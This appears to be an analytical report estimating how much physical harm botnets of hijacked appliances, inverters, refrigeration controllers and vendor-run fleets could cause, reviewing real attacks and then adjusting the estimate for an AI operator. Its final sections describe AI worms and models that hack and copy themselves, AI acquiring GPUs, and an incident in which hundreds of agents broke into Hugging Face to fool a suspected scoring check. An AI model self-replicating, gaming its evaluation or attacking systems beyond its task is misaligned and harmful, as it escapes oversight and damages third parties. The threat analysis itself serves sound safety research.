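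If that is right, the 2019 estimates of millions of devices do not apply to inverters. However, the simulation gives an upper limit on the damage, and the 66,000 devices are spread over more than 150 countries, an average of around 440 each. Fewer than a fifth were associated with known weaknesses. But the count covers only devices directly visible from the internet, so it could miss many that their manufacturers manage through a central service.

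Hui and colleagues studied inverters in Australia, where rooftop solar is unusually common, and answered "yes-and-no" to whether attacks on them threaten the whole grid. They found that attacking a fairly small share of the country's rooftop solar could be enough, but only with careful planning. It is fair to criticize relying on the N-1 rule, because it prepares grids for accidents, such as the loss of a power station, while an attacker can choose the worst moment. However, Hui and colleagues think some earlier studies exaggerated the danger by leaving out inertia.

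In autumn 2026, several European warnings focused on solar power. *Des pirates pourraient éteindre des milliers de panneaux solaires à distance* (Boero, 2026) reported that a group of experts said control of many inverters could destabilise the grid. *Solceller kan bli hackarnas väg in i elnätet* (Evertiq, 2026) covered a Danish report that described small private installations as especially exposed.

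Later work suggests that hijacked demand is a somewhat more serious threat than it seemed in 2019. For a large grid run according to its own rules, the threat still looks much smaller than the 2018 prediction. Hijacked generation looks like a worse threat, but researchers have studied it less.

### No grid has failed this way

There is no public record of anyone disturbing a power grid by hijacking customers' appliances. Lakshminarayana, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Cybersecurity Threats to Power Grid Operations from the Demand-Side Response Ecosystem*, knew of no cyberattack that had changed demand by even several megawatts. The real attacks on appliances they cited were isolated, such as one that made a vehicle charger's screen show inappropriate images.

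The nearest event so far came in October 2026, when attackers hijacked refrigeration controllers in about 700 French supermarkets, according to *Supermarket Refrigeration Attack Widens to Copeland, Dixell Controllers* (Kovacs, 2026). They set refrigerators and freezers to defrost, and *Refrigeration Controller Hack Spoils Food Across European Supermarkets* (Arghire, 2026) reports that food spoiled. *Danfoss er igen involveret i cyberangreb* (B.T., 2026) reported a second wave about three weeks later. The attackers hijacked actuators on a large scale, but the reported harm was to food, not to the grid.

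Attackers disrupted renewable energy sites in Poland in December 2025. Those sites generate power, whereas household appliances consume it, so the attack is only indirect evidence about appliances.

Everyday life provides better evidence of how grids cope with sudden changes in demand. When England beat Germany in the European football championship, British demand rose by about 1.6 gigawatts after the final whistle as viewers switched on appliances. In April 2020, the Indian government asked people to turn off their lights together, and demand fell by 31 gigawatts. Lakshminarayana and colleagues explain that both grids stayed balanced because their operators expected the changes and had prepared for them. Nobody would announce a hijacking in advance, so these events show only that a grid can handle a large coordinated change when its operators have time to prepare.

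Britain also requires vehicle chargers to wait a random time, up to ten minutes, before acting on a command. If a million chargers receive the same command, they then switch on gradually enough for the grid's normal controls to keep up. The delay protects the grid only if an intruder cannot turn it off, the same condition that applied to the garage door and the traffic lights.

In 2018 Soltan said the threat was "not critical now" but could become very critical in five or ten years. No such attack has happened in the eight years since, but that is weak evidence of safety because the criminals who run most botnets have little to gain from a blackout.

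### Comparing appliances with real botnets

Mirai had about 600,000 devices at its peak and Kimwolf had around 2 million, both more than the few hundred thousand appliances in the Polish simulation. Those counts alone don't show that anybody has had a botnet big enough to black out a country. The *Princeton Alumni Weekly* made a similar comparison, writing that 200,000 was "not a very large number" of machines for a hacker to collect.

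But those botnets consisted mostly of cameras, video recorders, routers and TV boxes. Mozi, another large botnet, infected the same sort of equipment, according to Microsoft. Such devices use very little electricity. If each of Mirai's 600,000 devices drew 10 watts, which is a guess, together they would draw 6 megawatts, as much as 1,200 electric water heaters at the 5 kilowatts each that Soltan and colleagues assume. The botnet's operator could not add those 6 megawatts to demand, because the devices were already on.

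How much a botnet could disturb a grid depends heavily on the type of device it controls. Britain's grid company compared the surge after the football match to 888,000 kettles or 320 million light bulbs. A camera's power use is much closer to a light bulb's than a kettle's, so a botnet would need far more cameras than kettles to produce the same surge.

The relevant measure is the power an infected device can control, which may be much more than the device itself uses. A smart thermostat uses almost no electricity but can switch on an air conditioner that uses a thousand watts or more. An ordinary camera or router controls practically no power beyond its own.

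Appliances must also be connected to a grid to disturb it, whereas a flood of internet traffic can come from anywhere. Soltan and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement could make it much harder to hijack enough appliances. Botnets usually spread over dozens of countries, so only part of *N* is relevant to any one grid.

For this kind of harm, an estimator can replace *H* with the power an operator could switch:

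*P* = *N* × *q* × *g* × *w*,

where *q* is the share of infected devices that control a high-power appliance, *g* is the share of those on the same grid, and *w* is the average power that each can add or remove. Take three million infected devices, and suppose that 5 percent control such an appliance, that a tenth of those are on one grid, and that each can switch 2 kilowatts. The result is 30 megawatts, about a fiftieth of the surge after the football match. If all three million controlled appliances on the same grid, it would be 6 gigawatts. The two answers differ by a factor of 200, although the headline size of the botnet is the same.

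Even so, *q* may not stay low. Soltan and colleagues calculated that North American homes with smart thermostats had 35 gigawatts of air conditioning in 2018, assuming two air conditioners in each home. That figure includes every thermostat from every manufacturer, whereas a botnet can take over at most those that share a weakness. A company that manages chargers or thermostats for many customers could raise that limit, because its own systems can command all of those devices. The British government plans security rules for companies that control large loads, and Maksud and Lakshminarayana think studies like theirs could help decide which companies the rules should cover.

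A grid responds to a jump in demand within seconds, and no botnet takedown on record has been nearly that fast. Cutting the control channel can prevent the first disturbance only if it happens before the botnet's operator sends the command. After that, the outcome depends on the grid's reserves and protections, and a takedown can only prevent a second attempt.

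## Reviewing what attackers have physically done through connected machines

Attackers have stopped turbines, cut off heating and spoiled food through machines they controlled remotely, though no botnet has disturbed a power grid. These cases are the best evidence about *h*, the share of devices with actuators where a command does harm. They also suggest that attackers usually need far longer to prepare than a botnet takes to spread.

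### Poland, 29 December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers tried to destroy equipment at more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms. They also attacked a combined heat and power plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, investigated. Its *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published in January 2026, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction.

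Electricity from a wind or solar farm passes through a substation, which raises the voltage and connects the farm to the grid. These substations usually have no staff. The local grid company monitors and controls each one through a remote terminal unit, a small industrial computer that sends readings and receives commands. The attackers damaged these units so they could no longer start or run. They also disabled the converters that carry messages between the substation and the grid company. In two cases they disabled protection relays, which detect faults and isolate them, and at some farms they wiped the computers that display the state of the substation.

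The grid companies lost contact with the farms, but the turbines and solar panels kept generating electricity without supervision because they don't need constant commands to run.

The attackers could perhaps have done more, since CERT Polska thought their access was good enough to create a risk of interrupting generation. But it also reported that the Polish grid would have stayed stable that day even if all 30 farms had stopped. *Coordinated Cyberattacks Hit Polish Power Plants, Impacting Over 30 Sites* (2026), by Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, put the capacity of the affected sites at about 1.2 gigawatts, or roughly 5 percent of the national total. That is about the output of one large nuclear reactor, the kind of loss that the N-1 rule already covers.

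At the large heat plant, the attackers tried to destroy data. Security software detected the changes to files and stopped the destructive program on more than 100 computers where it was already running. A modified version failed later the same day, although the attackers overwrote disks on at least one server. Intruders had first entered the plant's network between March and May, and were particularly interested in its industrial control systems. CERT Polska could not confirm that they were the same people. If they were, they had access for more than seven months and did not affect the heat supply.

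Machinery did stop at a second, smaller plant, which supplies heat to about 50,000 residents. The public learned of this only in August 2026, from CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. At about seven in the morning, the attackers shut down a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system, and locked the staff out of the controllers. About half an hour later, the operators began to reset the controllers and restore their programs from backups. The attackers remained in the network until about ten. The outage was short, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity.

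Contractors were doing maintenance at the plant that day, so the staff first blamed one of them for the stoppage and reported it only for information. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew about the other attacks, and then needed more than three months to work out what had happened. Without those other attacks, the stoppage might well have been recorded as a contractor's mistake, so the public record probably misses some attacks with small physical effects.

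In January, the Polish government's *Poland stops cyberattacks on energy infrastructure* (2026) said there was "no blackout or other negative consequences". It was right about the blackout. Politicians disagreed about how close the country had come to one. Prime Minister Donald Tusk said that a blackout "was never on the table", as Polskie Radio reported, while Euromaidan Press' *Russia nearly shut down Poland’s power grid in December cyberattack, minister confirms* (2026) reported a more alarming view from Deputy Prime Minister Krzysztof Gawkowski. The analysis of the farms supports Tusk. Losing heat may have been the greater danger, because a neighbouring country can send electricity but not hot water.

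The industrial security company Dragos took part in the response, and its *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* calls this the first major coordinated attack on small, scattered energy sites. Many of the sites had similar equipment and configurations, so the attackers could reuse at one site what had worked at another. According to Dragos, they would have needed either deeper knowledge of particular sites or the same access to many more of them to cause outages.

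Nearly every device the attackers reached in the substations helped run physical equipment, so *a* was close to 1, far higher than in any botnet of cameras. But *h* was close to zero for customers losing power and much higher for damaged equipment. Because *h* can differ enormously between harms, anyone estimating it should state which harm they mean.

### Attacks on single plants and grids

The group that Dragos holds responsible, with moderate confidence, overlaps with Sandworm, a team of Russian state hackers that had caused two blackouts in Ukraine. (CERT Polska found stronger links to a different Russian group.) On 23 December 2015, Sandworm cut the power at three Ukrainian distribution companies. The blackout affected about 225,000 customers according to a US government alert, or more than 230,000 people according to ThaiCERT's *Sandworm Hackers Target Polish Power Plants Using DynoWiper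 Malware* (2026). Investigators concluded that the attackers had spent at least six months inside the companies' networks. Staff drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand within about six hours.

The second blackout, in December 2016, started at one transmission substation and left part of Kyiv without power for about an hour. Staff again restored power manually. Ukraine's grid still had people and switches that could work without the computers, but a newer, more automated grid may not.

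An attack in Ukraine in January 2024 did more harm to households. Attackers interfered with the controllers of a heating company in Lviv, leaving more than 600 apartment buildings without heating for almost two days in freezing weather. They may have gained access nine months earlier. Although the attack affected only one company in one city, its physical effects were among the most serious of any cyberattack, because hot water was the buildings' only source of heating.

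Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, is the clearest example of the gap between infection and physical effect. The security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers by September of that year. Its developers had programmed the worm to interfere only with a specific arrangement of industrial equipment, which matched the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that Stuxnet may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges there. Iran replaced them. Natanz is the only site where the worm is known to have caused physical damage, but Stuxnet was designed to be selective, so a less selective worm might have done more.

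Attackers have also targeted safety equipment. In 2017, attackers reached the system that shuts down a refinery in Saudi Arabia when conditions become dangerous. US prosecutors say the attackers' interference caused two emergency shutdowns. The system stopped the plant when it detected a fault in itself, as designed. But the attackers had got into a safety system that was supposed to be separate from the machinery it guarded, so such systems are not necessarily out of reach.

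### Water systems

Water utilities have suffered more known attacks, mostly with smaller effects. Many utilities are small and have controllers that anyone can reach over the internet. According to a joint advisory by US and allied agencies, hackers linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards broke into at least 75 controllers from late 2023, including at least 34 in the American water sector. In most places they only put a political message on the operators' screens. At Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, staff switched a pumping station to manual operation and customers kept their water.

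In April 2025, someone opened a valve at a small dam in Bremanger, Norway, releasing about 500 extra litres of water per second for four hours before anybody noticed. Nobody was hurt, since the river could carry far more. Norway's security police blamed Russian hackers.

In July 2026, hackers struck utilities in several states in a coordinated campaign, the most widespread attack on American water systems. Lyngaas reported in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (2026) that some utilities warned residents to boil their water, and some took their systems offline and ran them by hand. A boil-water notice is a precaution and does not show that anyone contaminated the supply. Investigators suspect groups linked to Iran, according to *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026).

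The attack on Alpena Township in Michigan had a typical result. DysruptionHub's *Alpena Township, Michigan, restores water and sewer monitoring after cyberattack* reports that the township lost remote monitoring of its water and sewers on 27 July, but both services continued safely, and it later restored the monitoring. As at the Polish farms, the equipment kept working while the monitoring was down.

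Future attacks on water systems could be more serious. In November 2026, researchers at Palo Alto Networks described 18 months of preparation by an Iranian-linked group that targets industrial controllers. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) summarises their findings. The group had moved from putting slogans on screens in 2023 to changing the controllers' programs and falsifying the readings that operators see. False readings are a particular concern because nearly every recovery described so far began when a staff member noticed something wrong.

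### Supermarket refrigerators

The French finance minister said that an attack overnight from 11 to 12 October 2026 affected about 700 of the country's 10,000 supermarkets, as ABC News' *Cyberattack targeting refrigeration systems hits 700 supermarkets* (2026) reported. Early counts were lower, at around 400 stores in three chains. Before this attack, an analyst could reasonably have said that every attack with serious physical effects had involved one organisation or a handful of sites.

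The attackers needed little knowledge of any individual store. Commercial freezers have a defrost function that melts ice on their cooling parts, and the attackers kept it running with a target temperature of 50 degrees Celsius, according to Xinhua's *France : plusieurs centaines de supermarchés touchés par une cyberattaque* (2026). That command has much the same effect in every store, whereas the effect of stopping a controller in a power plant depends on what the engineers there connected to it.

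Losses from spoiled food may have reached several million euros nationally, but they did not threaten the country's food supply. Frozen food warms slowly, which gave staff a chance to act. Dominique Schelcher, chief executive of the supermarket chain Coopérative U, wrote on X that 80 of its 2,000 stores were affected and that most of those kept their refrigeration running, ABC News reported. Investigators were also looking into possible fires.

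Owners reacted unusually fast. Four days after the attack, Poireault (2026), in *France*, reported a 71 percent drop in the number of Danfoss refrigeration controllers in France reachable over the internet. Danfoss, a Danish company, made many of the affected controllers. By comparison, nearly two weeks of publicity after the first Code Red outbreak had lowered the ceiling by only about a quarter. A shop manager whose freezer is thawing has a strong reason to disconnect the controller, while someone whose camera belongs to a botnet may never notice. Harm to the owner therefore shortens *R*, at least when the harm is visible.

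Despite the news, the attackers struck again three weeks later, on the night of 1 November, and hit stores in other countries. Refrigerators heated up in more than 100 stores, as Kovacs reported in *Over 100 European Stores Hit as Supermarket Fridge Attacks Return* (2026). The victims included at least 17 companies in the Netherlands, and Danfoss confirmed that the models were the same as in France, according to B.T.'s *Danfoss involveret i cyberangreb* (2026).

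A Belgian refrigeration company told the news agency Belga that its technicians had worked all night and morning to disconnect the affected units. Most of its customers had already moved to a secure connection after the French attack, and a thorough repair required physical changes to the units as well as new software. In Sweden, the Ica chain said the attack had affected only a few stores, which were connected outside its central network. *Second wave of refrigeration cyberattacks hits European supermarkets* (Zorz, 2026) also quotes a security researcher who said that many of the units were so old that no patch existed for them.

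By mid-November the list of countries had grown to more than ten. DomainTools Investigations' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026) also reports attempted attacks on British meat-processing plants and, more worryingly, tampering with cold stores at three sites of France's national blood service. A command that ruins ice cream in one building could ruin medical supplies in another, so *h* depends on what the owner keeps in the machine.

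### Cars

Most of the car hacking the public has heard about was done by researchers, who had permission or used their own vehicles. In 2015, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek remotely interfered with a Jeep while a journalist who had agreed to the experiment drove it on an American highway. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles to update their software. The cars' mobile carrier also blocked the route the researchers had used, which protected owners who never responded to the recall.

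In 2024, another group of researchers found they could unlock and start millions of Kia cars through Kia's online services. Kia fixed the fault about two months after the researchers reported it and found no sign that anyone had used it maliciously.

In 2010, a former employee of a car dealer in Austin, Texas, got into a website that controlled devices the dealer had installed in its customers' cars. The devices let the dealer stop a car from starting if its owner fell behind on payments. The attacker disabled more than 100 cars and made some sound their horns in the middle of the night. Owners missed work and had their cars towed. The system could not stop a car that was already running, so the attacker could not use it to cause a crash. The dealer ended the attack by changing its employees' passwords.

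Car thieves also use electronic tools, but they normally have to stand near the car, so their thefts are poor precedents for an operator who wants to command thousands of vehicles remotely.

### Robots

In May 2024, attackers took over Ecovacs robot vacuum cleaners in several American cities, shouted racist abuse through the speakers and, in one home, used the robot to chase the family's dog. Australia's public broadcaster, which investigated the attacks, had already demonstrated with a researcher's help that it could watch a person through one of these robots. Ecovacs said the attackers had used passwords stolen elsewhere and promised owners a security update.

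In February 2026, a man building his own remote control for his DJI vacuum cleaner discovered that it also gave him access to about 7,000 other people's vacuum cleaners in 24 countries. He reported the flaw instead of exploiting it, and DJI fixed it. Vacuum cleaners are too weak to do much physical harm, but the same kind of flaw could give someone access to stronger machines.

Researchers have also taken control of some humanoid robots, which are stronger. In September 2025, two researchers demonstrated an attack on humanoids and robot dogs made by the Chinese company Unitree, and warned that one infected robot could infect others nearby. Unitree responded that it had fixed most of the problems and would send out updates. The research firm Omdia estimates that manufacturers shipped only about 13,000 humanoids in 2025, so even a worm that infected all of them would create a small botnet.

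Industrial robots can injure people, so factories normally keep them behind barriers. In 2017, researchers at the security company Trend Micro and the Polytechnic University of Milan altered the movements of an ABB robot arm in their laboratory. ABB issued fixes. A small error in how a robot welds or cuts could do more harm than a wild movement, because defective products might leave the factory before anybody noticed.

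### How many machines there are

The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.66 million industrial robots working in factories in 2024, with more than half a million installed that year. Juniper Research, a market research firm, estimated that there were 192 million connected vehicles in 2023 and forecast 367 million for 2027.

Both numbers are much larger than any botnet, and either would be an alarming value of *N*, but in each case the ceiling on how many machines an attacker could control is lower. The count of industrial robots includes those with no connection outside the factory. The count of vehicles includes many whose connection carries only maps, music or an emergency call, and the vehicles' manufacturers use different systems. The ceiling for the supermarket refrigerators was probably far lower, in the thousands. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration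 at hundreds of French supermarkets*, reports that before the attacks, researchers at the security company Claroty had counted more than 2,700 Danfoss refrigeration controllers exposed to the internet. Nobody has established that the attackers used the weaknesses those researchers had found, but the count gives the rough scale.

### Are physical effects always few and local?

The table lists the main attacks on real sites. Times are approximate, and preparation time starts at the earliest known sign of the attackers, so the true figure may be longer.

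| Attack | Sites | Preparation | Physical effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, discovered 2010 | one enrichment plant | unknown | about 1,000 centrifuges, by one estimate | Iran replaced them |
| Ukraine, December 2015 | three power companies | six months or more | about 225,000 customers lost power | by hand, within hours |
| Lviv, January 2024 | one heating company | possibly nine months | more than 600 buildings lost heating | almost two days |
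| Bremanger, April 2025 | one dam | unknown | valve open for four hours | staff closed it |
| Poland, December 2025, farms | more than 30 | at least three weeks at some | equipment damaged, generation continued | no published time |
| Poland, December 2025, smaller heat plant | one | up to 11 days | turbine and water treatment stopped | from backups; supply continued |
| US water, July 2026 | utilities in several states | unknown | monitoring lost, boil-water notices | manual operation |
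| France, October 2026 | about 700 stores | weeks | food spoiled | owners disconnected controllers |
| Other European countries, November 2026 | more than 100 stores | three weeks or more | food spoiled | technicians disconnected units |

Even the largest of these attacks was tiny compared with a botnet. The Kimwolf botnet had nearly 3,000 times as many devices as there were stores in the French attack. Until 2026, most of the attacks were also specific to one site, as one would expect if attackers have to understand a physical process before they can do much with it.

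The supermarket attacks suggest a more exact rule. Physical effects stay local when what a command does depends on the site, and can spread widely when the same command does the same harm everywhere. Refrigerators, heaters, pumps and door locks are closer to the second case than power plants are. The attackers apparently didn't need to study each store, so the number of exposed controllers was probably what limited the attacks to hundreds of stores.

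Preparation times only partly support this reading. Euronews' *Hackers probed Europe’s fridge systems weeks before cyberattacks* (2026) reports that attackers probed refrigeration systems weeks before the attacks, compared with months for the Ukrainian power companies and possibly the Lviv heating company. But the attack on the smaller Polish plant, which was as site-specific as anything in the table, took at most 11 days to prepare. The attackers only needed to stop the controllers, and the staff could undo that from backups. Making a turbine damage itself would presumably have taken more knowledge. An analyst can therefore assume short preparation for crude effects, but should also assume that operators will often recover from them quickly.

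Criminals who run botnets seem to have left actuators alone at least partly because they lacked a motive to attack them. By contrast, governments or researchers have linked most of the physical attacks in the table to states, and none of the attackers is known to have asked for money. France attributes the refrigeration attacks to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, according to DomainTools Investigations. The record of criminal botnets is therefore little evidence about *h* for an operator with other aims.

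### Fleets run from one vendor's servers

The supermarket attackers had to reach the controllers of each store. According to B.T.'s *Danfoss-systemer ramt i cyberangreb på franske supermarkeder* (2026), Danfoss said its own systems and networks were unaffected. Many newer machines, however, take commands and updates from servers that their manufacturer runs, and whoever controlled those servers might command the whole fleet at once. *N* would then be the size of the fleet and *T* the time it takes to send a message, without any doubling.

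An accident shows how fast this can be. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update and withdrew it 78 minutes later, less time than Mirai needed to double twice at its published rate. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, which is more machines than Mirai and Kimwolf had combined. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and many computers had to be repaired in person, which took days.

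Attackers did something similar on purpose in February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine. They used the management network of the satellite company Viasat to disable tens of thousands of modems across Europe. The German manufacturer Enercon lost remote contact with 5,800 wind turbines as a result, but the turbines kept generating power, just as the Polish farms did almost four years later. Viasat sent out nearly 30,000 replacement modems.

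Neither event directly moved an actuator. The nearest case that did was in November 2024, when somebody in China remotely disabled solar inverters in the United States and elsewhere, apparently during a commercial dispute between a manufacturer and a distributor. Reuters reported this in 2025 but could not determine how many inverters had stopped. The ability to switch off other people's equipment seems to have come from the business relationship rather than from hacking.

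Some fleet owners have started checking for this ability. In 2025, Ruter, the public transport company for the Oslo region, tested an electric bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong. It found that Yutong could access the bus's battery and power controls to update them, and so could in theory stop the bus. Ruter had no evidence that Yutong had ever done so.

Even an intruder who controls a vendor's servers faces limits. The machines may accept only certain commands. In Austin, for example, the intruder could keep cars from starting but could not stop cars that were already running. Vendors often send updates to a small group of machines first. A company that notices the intrusion can also shut off its own servers without waiting for a registry or a court, so *C* might be hours instead of months. But an intruder who has time to replace the machines' software may lock the vendor out, and then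 someone has to visit each machine.

No published attack has caused widespread physical harm through a vendor's servers, so nobody can reliably estimate the probability of one, and averaging it into the rest of the estimate would be misleading. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a vendor runs two million machines, that a command could cause harm through a tenth of them, and that an AI has a one in a thousand chance of gaining control of the servers. The expected number of machines the AI could use to do harm is 200, about as many as in a modest attack on supermarkets, but the actual number would be either zero or 200,000. An estimate should therefore list each large fleet separately, with its size, the commands its machines accept, and how quickly its vendor could cut the connection.

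## Adjusting the estimate for an AI operator

People ran all the botnets described so far. An AI operator would probably change some of the six quantities in the estimate a lot and others hardly at all. The number of devices reached (*N*) and the time it takes to reach them (*T*) depend partly on how fast the operator finds weaknesses, which AI models have become good at. The share of devices with actuators (*a*) depends mostly on what people have connected to the internet.

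Researchers have measured in laboratories how AI-driven software spreads, and in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents broke into a real company's systems. Criminals have also used AI tools heavily since the autumn. No AI took over physical machines in any of these cases, so they are evidence mainly about *N*, *T* and *C*.

### A ceiling that moves faster

Each past worm carried a fixed set of weaknesses that its author chose in advance, and it ran out of machines to infect once enough owners had patched those weaknesses. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a laboratory worm that used an AI model to examine each machine it encountered and work out an attack for it, so the worm was not limited to a fixed set.

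The researchers released the worm on an isolated virtual network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices. The model was open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it. It needed only one GPU, the type of processor that runs large AI models. In 15 runs of seven days each, the worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or 62 percent of the network.

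The worm gained a high level of control over 23.1 machines on average, which the paper gives as 73.8 percent of the network. That looks like a mistake, because 23.1 is 70 percent of the network's 33 machines. It is 73.8 percent of 31.3, the average number of weaknesses the worm identified.

Guan and colleagues gave every machine a common weakness, so the 62 percent is the share of the ceiling that the worm reached in a week (*N*/*K*), not the share of real machines that are vulnerable. A company would also have staff and monitoring software working against the worm, but the researchers deliberately left out features that would have helped it hide.

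More important for *K*, their worm exploited three weaknesses that became public in 2026, after the model's training data ended. Before Code Red and Slammer, owners had weeks or months to install a patch. Guan and colleagues argue that a worm able to use a weakness within days of its disclosure could outpace patching at many, if not most, organisations. The ceiling on any day would then include every machine a few days behind on updates, across many products at once. Botnets would still grow in steps, but the steps would come closer together.

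An AI operator could also lengthen *R*, because patches might protect devices for less time. If the operator can find another weakness in a patched device, the patch works more like a restart, and the infected population settles at a higher level. The size of the increase depends on how many weaknesses each device has, and an old refrigeration controller probably has more than a new phone.

Defenders use AI to find weaknesses too. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that large technology companies now fix hundreds of weaknesses in a single update. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system used in many connected devices, patched more than a thousand in one month. These fixes reduce the number of self-updating machines an attacker could take over, but they do little for TV boxes and cameras that never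 get updates, which botnets already rely on. An estimate should therefore raise *K* more for neglected equipment than for computers and phones.

### How fast copies spread in the laboratory

The laboratory worm grew from one machine to about 21 in seven days. That is 4.4 doublings, or one about every 38 hours on average, which is 30 times as long as Mirai's published doubling time of 75 minutes. But both figures are averages, and growth may have been much faster at the start in each case.

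*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) measured a narrower ability. Researchers at the non-profit Palisade Research told AI models to break into another computer and set up a working copy of an AI model there.

| Model | Released | Attempts, excluding refusals | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 36 | 81% |
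| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | not given | 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | not given | 48 | 33% |

The Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models could not, because their developers keep the "weights", the numbers that make up a trained model, on their own computers. Claude and GPT copied a Qwen model instead.

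The percentages leave out attempts in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 attempts, and counting those as failures lowers its success rate to 15 percent. Leaving out refusals makes sense for a misaligned AI, which would be following its own aim and not someone's request. The lower figure is more relevant for a criminal giving orders to a commercial model.

In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread in a chain across four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in two hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction. The chain grew by one machine at a time, with each copy taking about 54 minutes, so its speed can't be compared directly with Mirai's doubling time. For the number of machines to double every 54 minutes, every copy would have to keep finding new targets and successfully copying itself to them.

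In tests with the larger Qwen model, the success rate fell from 19 percent at the first machine to 9 percent at the second and 6 percent at the third. If the three steps are independent, all three would succeed about once in a thousand tries. A copy can try again after a failure, so the low success rate slows the spread but doesn't stop it.

Air and colleagues acknowledge that their targets were easy. Each had a single simple weakness and no defensive software, and the models were told which machine to attack. They think finding suitable machines on the real internet would probably be the main bottleneck. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, and the improvement from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 took only nine months, so today's models would probably do better on the same targets.

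The paper contrasts the 30 to 60 minutes each copy takes with the ten days a typical organisation takes to notice an intruder. The contrast is alarming but doesn't help much in estimating *N*. Doubling every hour for ten days would mean 240 doublings and more machines than there are atoms in the Earth, so the number of suitable servers would stop the growth long before then.

An AI operator is most likely to shorten *T* by finding a working method sooner. In a case like Kimwolf's, AI could plausibly cut the months of searching and failed attempts to weeks or less. It could save much less time on regrowth after a takedown, which takes only days.

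### Where an AI could run

A camera or router cannot run a large AI model. The larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes and needs two data-centre GPUs. A cheap camera has no such processor and usually has less than one gigabyte of memory. A large AI model could command the camera but would have to run on other hardware.

This limit applied in both laboratory studies. In the worm study, small devices relied on infected machines with GPUs for all their reasoning. In the Palisade study, every target had to be a server with suitable GPUs, and few servers on the internet have them.

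An AI's botnet would therefore consist of a small number of machines that run the model and a possibly much larger number of devices that only carry out commands. Hijacking three million cameras would not make the AI any better at planning. The cameras would also need a control channel, which defenders could cut as with any other botnet. The machines running the model would be harder to deal with, because each could hold a complete copy of it and keep operating without the others. Guan and colleagues point out that removing any single machine would not stop such a worm.

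Processing power limits *N* far more if the AI has to tailor its attack to each device. Mirai used the same method on every device, and an AI could write software of that sort once and leave it to spread. If tailoring took an hour of GPU time per device (a made-up figure), reaching three million devices in a day would take 125,000 GPUs running around the clock.

Guan and colleagues write that each new infection costs the attacker nothing, because the worm runs on stolen processors. The attacker spends no money, but each infection still takes processing time. An estimate that assumes a botnet the size of Mirai and an attack tailored to each device should therefore include how many GPUs the AI has and where it got them.

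The AI might be able to rent computers instead of stealing them. According to Air and colleagues, renting a GPU that can run the smaller Qwen models costs one or two dollars an hour. The most capable models need much more hardware, and such a model would first have to get its weights out of its developer's systems or recreate them. It could also keep running on the developer's computers, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

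### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with tens of thousands of agents, AI models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they began looking for help.

OpenAI let in three outside investigators, one from Redwood Research and two from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Around 95 percent of the agents involved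 were copies of an unreleased research model, and most of the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents were apparently trying to pass the test. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scoring worked, because they expected a check on how they had obtained their answers and wanted to fool it. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had no such check. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers, so they could have submitted them and passed without attacking anyone. The case is relevant to scenarios about misaligned AI because hundreds of agents broke into another company's systems without aiming to harm it or gain power.

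The agents organised themselves quickly. Within three hours of the first message, 53 of them had posted on the board. One agent took over its predecessor's notes and handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed on parts of theirs. During the attack, agents specialised in different parts of the work. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active at that stage took part, although many had recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing but would give the others useful information.

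Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that no single agent of similar ability could have. This suggests that an AI running a botnet would not be short of skilled labour. Satori had at least three people working on it, while an AI with hundreds of agents could look for weaknesses in many products at once and share whatever worked.

The group was also less robust than one might infer from these numbers. Agents duplicated work and got into conflicts over shared systems. Early on 12 July many of them, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside their control ended their runs. Activity had already fallen sharply when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on the 13th. All the agents' reasoning ran on computers OpenAI controlled, so OpenAI could have ended the attack at any time if it had known about it.

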